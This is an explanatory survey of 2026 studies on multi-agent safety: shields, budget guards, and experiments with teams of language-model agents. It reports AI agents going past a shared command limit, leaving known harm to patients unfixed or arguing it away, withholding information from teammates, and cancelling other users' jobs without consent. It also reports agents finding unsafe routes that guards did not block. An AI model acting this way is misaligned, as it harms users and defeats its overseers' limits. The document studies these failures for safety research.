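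With several agents, a central shield can check their joint action. For the carts, it would permit every combination except both going. But *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) notes that the computation needed to build a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. The shield also has to receive all the agents' choices before any of them takes effect.

We could instead give each agent its own shield, but a simple division is too restrictive. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this with an example structured like the corridor. If each cart's shield permits only actions that are safe whatever the other cart does, both carts must wait forever. But if B's shield makes B wait, A's shield can safely let A go.

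The method gives each agent a local safety obligation, much like the guarantees in the contracts of the previous section. An algorithm accepts a set of obligations if

1. together they imply the global requirement, and
2. from the start onwards, each agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the obligations.

The obligations may rely on each other in a circle. In the earlier cart example, circular contracts failed because each cart could break its promise once the other had broken its own. Here each shield enforces its agent's obligation unconditionally, and the algorithm checks all the shields together, so no agent is the first to break its obligation.

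The computer builds a library of accepted sets before training begins. During training, the team tries one set for a number of episodes, measures its reward, and then keeps it or tries another. Every set in the library is safe, so the team can look for the most rewarding one without risking a violation.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments, comparing 15 versions of the learning algorithms. In one environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal, and the runner must always have a way back. An ordinary divided shield keeps the runner away from the doors because the holders could leave at any time. When the holders' shields make them stay on their plates, the runner can cross.

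In that environment and two others, no ordinary divided shield existed for the chosen requirement. Where one existed, the new method earned more reward and approached the results of a shielded learner under central control. In the largest cases, the search examined up to 12,001 sets of obligations and accepted up to 390. The learners can reach the best safe behaviour only if some set in the library permits it, and even then there is no proof that they will find it.

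Agents that see too little of their surroundings cause further difficulties. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested agents that had to reach separate targets on a small grid without communicating. The agents chose at random among the actions their shields permitted. The table shows the results for two agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield fails when no available action is known to be safe.

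| Shield | How far each agent sees | Collision | Shield fails | Both reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 72.7% | not applicable | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 2 squares | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 squares | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Permissive | 1 square | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Permissive | nothing around it | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The cautious shield prevented every collision, largely by making the agents stand still, and they reached their targets less often than agents with no shield. The permissive shield kept more safe moves available. But with three agents that each saw one square, even the permissive shield failed in 41.4% of trials. When each agent saw two squares, it failed in 2.2%.

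### A shared budget that no agent controls

Some limits apply only to a total. Suppose two agents share an unspent budget of 10. Either one can spend 6 without exceeding the budget, but if both do, they spend 12. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that agents who each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. The paper considers two remedies. Software outside the agents can track their total spending and refuse any that would exceed the budget, or the designer can divide the budget into separate quotas.

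Heng, who works at Tote AI, tested this on teams of language-model agents. A planner wrote the plan, an executor ran commands and a verifier checked the result. The team shared a limit of 20 command runs, and all the agents used gpt-6-sol. Each version of the experiment had five trials.

| Version | Trials over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
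| Software refuses commands after the 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 in every trial |
| Quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

The agents were working on the same task, so rival goals don't explain why they exceeded the limit. Showing them the count helped, since the median had been 70 without it, but they still didn't stop in time. A team can also make one agent responsible for safety, as the next section describes, but that agent must also act on what it sees.

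Five trials on one task with one model are weak evidence of how often teams overspend in general. The absence of overspending with refusal was expected, because software that correctly refuses the 21st command makes overspending impossible. The more useful finding is that refusal didn't noticeably hurt the work. The average progress score was 0.874 with refusal and 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas averaged 0.960, but the two remedies aren't directly comparable, because the teams with refusal also had to pass an extra check on the verifier's approval.

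In an earlier round of the same study, the guard made no difference because it counted a different quantity from the one the task limited, and teams issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A guard must also record how many commands are left, because knowing only whether any are left isn't enough to decide on a request for five. And it must check that number and deduct the new commands in a single operation, or two requests that arrive together could both pass and exceed the limit.

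### What refusal can and cannot enforce

A budget limit is a safety property, like the rule against crashes, because any run that breaks it does so at a definite step. A guard can enforce such a property by preventing that step. The guard needs a correct specification and enough information to recognise a dangerous action. It must also control every route by which the agents could act, and intervene while a safe action is still available.

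These conditions are hard to meet for language-model agents that use many tools. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that the guarantees from run-time monitoring cover only single actions or short sequences. In one study of agents that handled customer transactions, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak.

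The specification can also be wrong. On one benchmark covered by the review, language models correctly translated requirements into a formal planning language in only 25% to 34% of cases. A guard that enforces a mistranslated rule may block harmless actions and permit harmful ones.

A guard that can only refuse actions can't ensure that something eventually gets done. If both carts wait forever, the requirement G F a ∧ G F b fails, but no single step breaks it, so the guard has nothing to refuse. The software in the shared-budget experiment had the same limitation. It kept every team within 20 commands but couldn't make the agents do the right work with them, and only two of the five teams passed all of the task's checks.

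A deadline makes some of these requirements enforceable. "Each cart delivers at least once every ten steps" is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as ten steps pass without a delivery by one of the carts. A shield that controls both carts can enforce it by removing A's option to wait and B's option to go when A's deadline is near. This works because a cart that goes alone is certain to deliver. If a jammed motor or a locked door could prevent the delivery, no choice of actions would guarantee that it happens on time.

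The designer could guarantee endless deliveries by requiring A to go at every odd step and B at every even step, but that law would leave the firms no choices and would in effect choose the alternating profile for them.

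## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Agents built on language models receive their goals as written instructions, but they may not act on those goals as either theory assumes. A team told to pursue one goal may never form a joint plan, and agents told to serve separate users may not choose best replies to one another. Several experiments from 2026 let us check both assumptions.

### A shared goal with two incompatible targets

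Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same software tasks to single agents and to teams of nine. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight modules, one for each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, worked towards the same goal and shared a folder of files, but the coders couldn't message one another.

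The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test covered 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 cases. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a $1,000 average would pay for treating only 14 people. The agents knew both targets but could not meet both, so they had to choose a compromise.

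A second task, also impossible, was to recommend 50 news articles with very little misinformation and at least five million views. The table shows the difference between the teams' safety scores and those of single agents, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

| Anthropic model | Sepsis task | News task |
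|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so testing a model alone, or a team on a single task, does not reliably predict how its teams will behave in other settings. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that teams across 12 tasks served business goals better than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less closely.

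The shared goal in these tasks doesn't say how to weigh safety against cost or views. Until somebody adds a weighting, no strategy profile is team-optimal, and a team that saves money by making patients less safe hasn't strictly failed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the single agent's compromise as their standard, because it shows what the model chooses when it is responsible for the whole task. A higher safety score isn't necessarily better, since a program that treats everybody catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient.

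### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group are often slower to deal with a problem than people on their own, because each can leave it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. To look for it in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the record of every run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had seen the program miss sepsis cases, and whether any had then tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm said that another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing.

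Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This doesn't prove they caused it. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a team or a single agent, but not to testing or fixing the program, and a more careful plan might have led to both more testing and a better score. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's final score, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

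On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and that share is not statistically significant. Teams there seldom had a known problem to ignore, because they discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

The next table shows how much several changes raised the safety score of the sepsis teams, averaged over the five models.

| Change to the team | Gain in points | Share accounted for by testing, discovery and fixes |
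|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any agent's files. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made each coder more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks. On a third set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, a similar combination worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

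Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system was less effective. It didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's modules for safety. The teams that overran a shared limit on commands, even when every agent could see the count, had a similar problem.

No agent had a conflicting goal, so incentives don't explain the low safety scores. If we assume that the teams' goal put safety first, they also weren't stuck at a profile that was only person-by-person optimal, meaning one that no agent could improve by changing its own strategy alone. Any coder could have run the finished program and edited the shared files, and appointing one coder to do so was often enough. The low scores are evidence against the assumption that agents act on their goal whenever they can, more than against designing a team around one goal.

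### When helping costs nothing

A task with a clearer optimum avoids having to weigh two targets. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Agents could ask for pieces and send them at no cost, and a public list showed who held what. A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted finished work completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

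The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why models fell short. In one version the system made every request for the agents, and in another it answered every request truthfully. The table gives the results for four models from 2025 as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
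| OpenAI o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When the system answered requests for them, o3 agents did nearly as well as the simple program, so they could ask for information and use it. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information even though sharing it put them at no disadvantage. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini. In the ordinary version it answered about 95% of requests, and automating the requests cut its result from 50% to 17%, although extra help should not have lowered it. The many automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved.

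The payoffs in this experiment also didn't match the instructions. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information earned it nothing directly. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would have no immediate reason to send information or withhold it, but one pursuing the stated goal should always send it. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had withheld information, which suggests their own payoff influenced them despite the instruction. Models that had trouble carrying out the task gained more from explicit step-by-step rules.

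### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents with no built-in common goal. Each agent served a different user, and all the users drew on one shared resource. The study compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request, across four environments with 77 scenarios and up to five models. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5 teams whose agents could communicate. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got a timely appointment without another patient permanently losing theirs.

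| Environment | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | a lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers sharing a release queue | 92% | 81% | a known order of priority |
| Patients booking at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | stricter instructions on booking |
| Friends sharing an order or a trip | about twice the team's rate | | a check that agents had read their messages |

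In one computing scenario, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa are researchers who share a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model produces). Their 92 jobs start automatically and would use 288 million. If nobody intervenes, the jobs use up the budget after a little over five hours, before any finishes, and the group ends up with almost nothing. Most jobs need about 15 hours, and even the first stage of Rosa's project needs more than seven.

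When agents care only about their own users' jobs, it isn't an equilibrium for all of them to do nothing. The rules let any agent cancel any job, so if the others did nothing, Nadia's agent could cancel their users' jobs and complete all 40 of hers, using 72 million tokens. But agents often did nothing, especially in large teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

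GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and none for Opus 5 agents. These takeovers usually went with higher group scores, because stopping some jobs left enough of the budget to finish others, but that would be little help to a user whose work was cancelled without warning. Another model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

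Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead with no jobs of its own to the computing teams. Every version of the lead raised the group's score, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With four or eight users, teams whose lead ranked jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator. But the lead was told to spend the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone". Part of the lead's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions about the goal.

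### What the separate users do and don't explain

The other three environments suggest that agents with separate users fail only partly because their users want incompatible things.

In the release queue, each of four agents had to get its own user's change into the next software release, but there wasn't enough testing time for all four. The agents were also told to release the most valuable set of changes, so their instructions combined a shared goal with a personal one. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value. This rose to 97% when every agent also received the release manager's order of priority, although each user still wanted their own change released. Sonnet 5 teams reached 95% only when also told that the owner of the last item should stand down. Teams of both models did worse with a lead that had no guidance. Each version with a priority order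 was run at most five times per scenario.

In half of the clinic experiment's scenarios, each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrived over several calls. When the facts were spread over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded with 57% of patients and the coordinator with 93%. When the facts came in one call, the teams succeeded with 93% and the coordinator with 97%, so missing information accounted for most of that model's gap. For Opus 5, the gap was almost the same in both cases, at 14 points with scattered facts and 12 without. Its agents often had the facts but booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%.

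Timing was the main difficulty for the personal assistants. One user in each group made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but it had received the message by the time it ordered in only about half to two-thirds of runs. The researchers reran failed cases with and without a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it. Putting one lead in charge of ordering made almost no difference.

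None of these comparisons tests whether the agents were in equilibrium. For the computing and release scenarios, the researchers calculated the best group result but not what self-interested agents would do. A score of 30% could come from an equilibrium, from agents that fail to pursue their own users' interests, or from a mixture of the two.

### Agents that all make the same choice

Two other experiments used games simple enough to compare the agents' play with an equilibrium. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had to complete its own job on one of two servers, and no agent had a group goal. In the final round of one test, nine agents remained. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. The latest status report still listed A as down, but every agent saw a record of a recent successful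 request there.

Four of the five models tested sent nearly every request to A, which completed six jobs while B stood idle. This was not an equilibrium, because with nine agents at A, each had a 6/9 chance of success, while an agent that moved to B would have been certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues calculated an equilibrium in which every agent chooses A with probability 0.81, which completes 7.29 jobs on average.

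Sending seven agents to A and two to B is also an equilibrium, and it completes all eight jobs that the servers can handle. Each agent at A succeeds with probability 6/7, but would have only a 2/3 chance as the third agent at B. The agents therefore did worse than either equilibrium. Conflicting aims can't explain their result, since an agent that switched from A to B would have helped both itself and the group.

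The agents couldn't have calculated these probabilities exactly, because their prompts didn't mention that nine agents remained. But even when the prompt included that number, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time. The problem was that identical agents received identical information and had no reason to respond differently, like the two carts that run the same program and always move together.

The researchers then gave each agent a number with no instructions for using it. When the nine agents in a group had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs on average instead of 6, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 7.25 instead of about 5. When all nine had the same number, Sol completed only 5.12. These agents needed different numbers because they had to spread out, unlike the robots at the sliding door, which needed a shared coin to make the same choice. The numbers didn't help every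 model, and Haiku still sent every request to A.

The same group had earlier run a task in which agents shared a loss and had a target for how many of them should take part. According to the group's summary, agents that all saw the same identifier became unanimous in that task too, while private random numbers brought the loss close to that of independent choices. This suggests that a common goal doesn't solve the problem by itself, although the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

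*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents in the second game, a daily choice between two identical roads. Each agent had its own travel time, and a road used by n agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes. An even split is an equilibrium and gives everybody 60 minutes, the lowest possible average. When the agents received a tip about which road had been less crowded the day before, they averaged 64 minutes. When the tip also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes because nearly all the agents avoided that road.

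With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could cut that to 26 by being the only one to switch. Ezaki and colleagues point out that this split is not a Nash equilibrium either, but it lasted for all 100 rounds. Groups of people who received the same tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

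The size of the effect varied by model. The warning added only about three to five minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning doesn't always prevent crowding, since GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road.

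### Own rewards and equilibrium play

Agents can also do better than a Nash equilibrium. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each copy of the same model to maximise its own reward in games played once and without communication. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. With two players, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game.

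Players can score above 0 while still playing an equilibrium. In a game like High-Low, two players who both choose High are in equilibrium and score 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a better test because mutual defection is its only equilibrium. GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 0.5 or slightly higher there, so its copies often cooperated where purely self-interested players would defect.

The copies did worse when they had to choose different actions. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in such games, for much the same reason that the nine agents crowded onto one server. Most of the smaller models also did worse than equilibrium when four to six agents played in two teams with three actions each. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't run the two strongest models on the team games because of the cost.

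The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the rewards. In one game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they receive the same shares and each makes 0.9. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over ten rounds learned to bid low, but their prompt also explained why low bids help both sides and recommended punishing a partner who bids high. The experiment shows that the model can follow a cooperative strategy, but provides less evidence about whether it would find one unaided.

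*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents in an endlessly repeated game eventually come close to Nash equilibrium if they learn to predict the others from past play and respond well to those predictions. The drivers stuck on a crowded road kept responding badly to what they had experienced, so they don't contradict the theorem. But they show that an analyst can't assume that agents will meet its conditions, even after 100 rounds.

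### An experiment that would separate the causes

A coordinator differs from a team with separate users in several ways at once. It knows every request, it is clearly responsible for deciding, and its task covers all the users. When it does better, any of these differences could be the reason. A clearer experiment would keep the number of agents, the model and the tools the same, and vary three things independently:

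- **Goal:** each agent serves its own user, or all agents maximise the total value for all users.
- **Information:** each agent sees only its own user's request, or every agent sees all the requests and the value of each job.
- **Duty:** nobody is in charge, or one agent has the authority and the explicit task of deciding which jobs run.

This gives eight versions of the same scenario. If conflicting aims cause most of the loss, a common goal should improve the result even when nobody is in charge and information stays the same. If the agents lack information or a clear duty, supplying what is missing should help even when they serve separate users. Running all eight matters because the causes may interact. For example, a lead who doesn't know what the jobs are worth may choose badly, as the unguided leads in the release queue did.

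Earlier results suggest such interactions. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) notes that a team whose members each hold part of the evidence can do worse than one agent that has all of it. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), information about other agents' behaviour generally helped or did no harm when individual and group interests agreed. But in a game where agents could benefit from a common fund without contributing, groups did best without this information, because agents that had it mostly copied each other's low contributions.

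Researchers could check whether a poor result is an equilibrium by adapting the test that Adalat and colleagues used on their learning agents, and looking for a better strategy for one agent at a time. If an extensive search found none for any agent, the group might be stuck in a bad equilibrium.

Testing for diffusion of responsibility requires a separate experiment. In a random half of the sepsis runs, a script could test the finished program and show every coder the cases it missed. If safety scores recovered, that would mean the teams' main problem was that nobody had checked for missed cases, while scores that stayed low would mean the coders were seeing the harm and leaving it for others to fix.

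The number of tokens these experiments use is a reason to start small. Running each of the 74 scenarios in the *Worse Together* benchmark once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or an average of 46 million per scenario. At that average, running each of the eight versions 20 times would take about 7.4 billion tokens for a single scenario.
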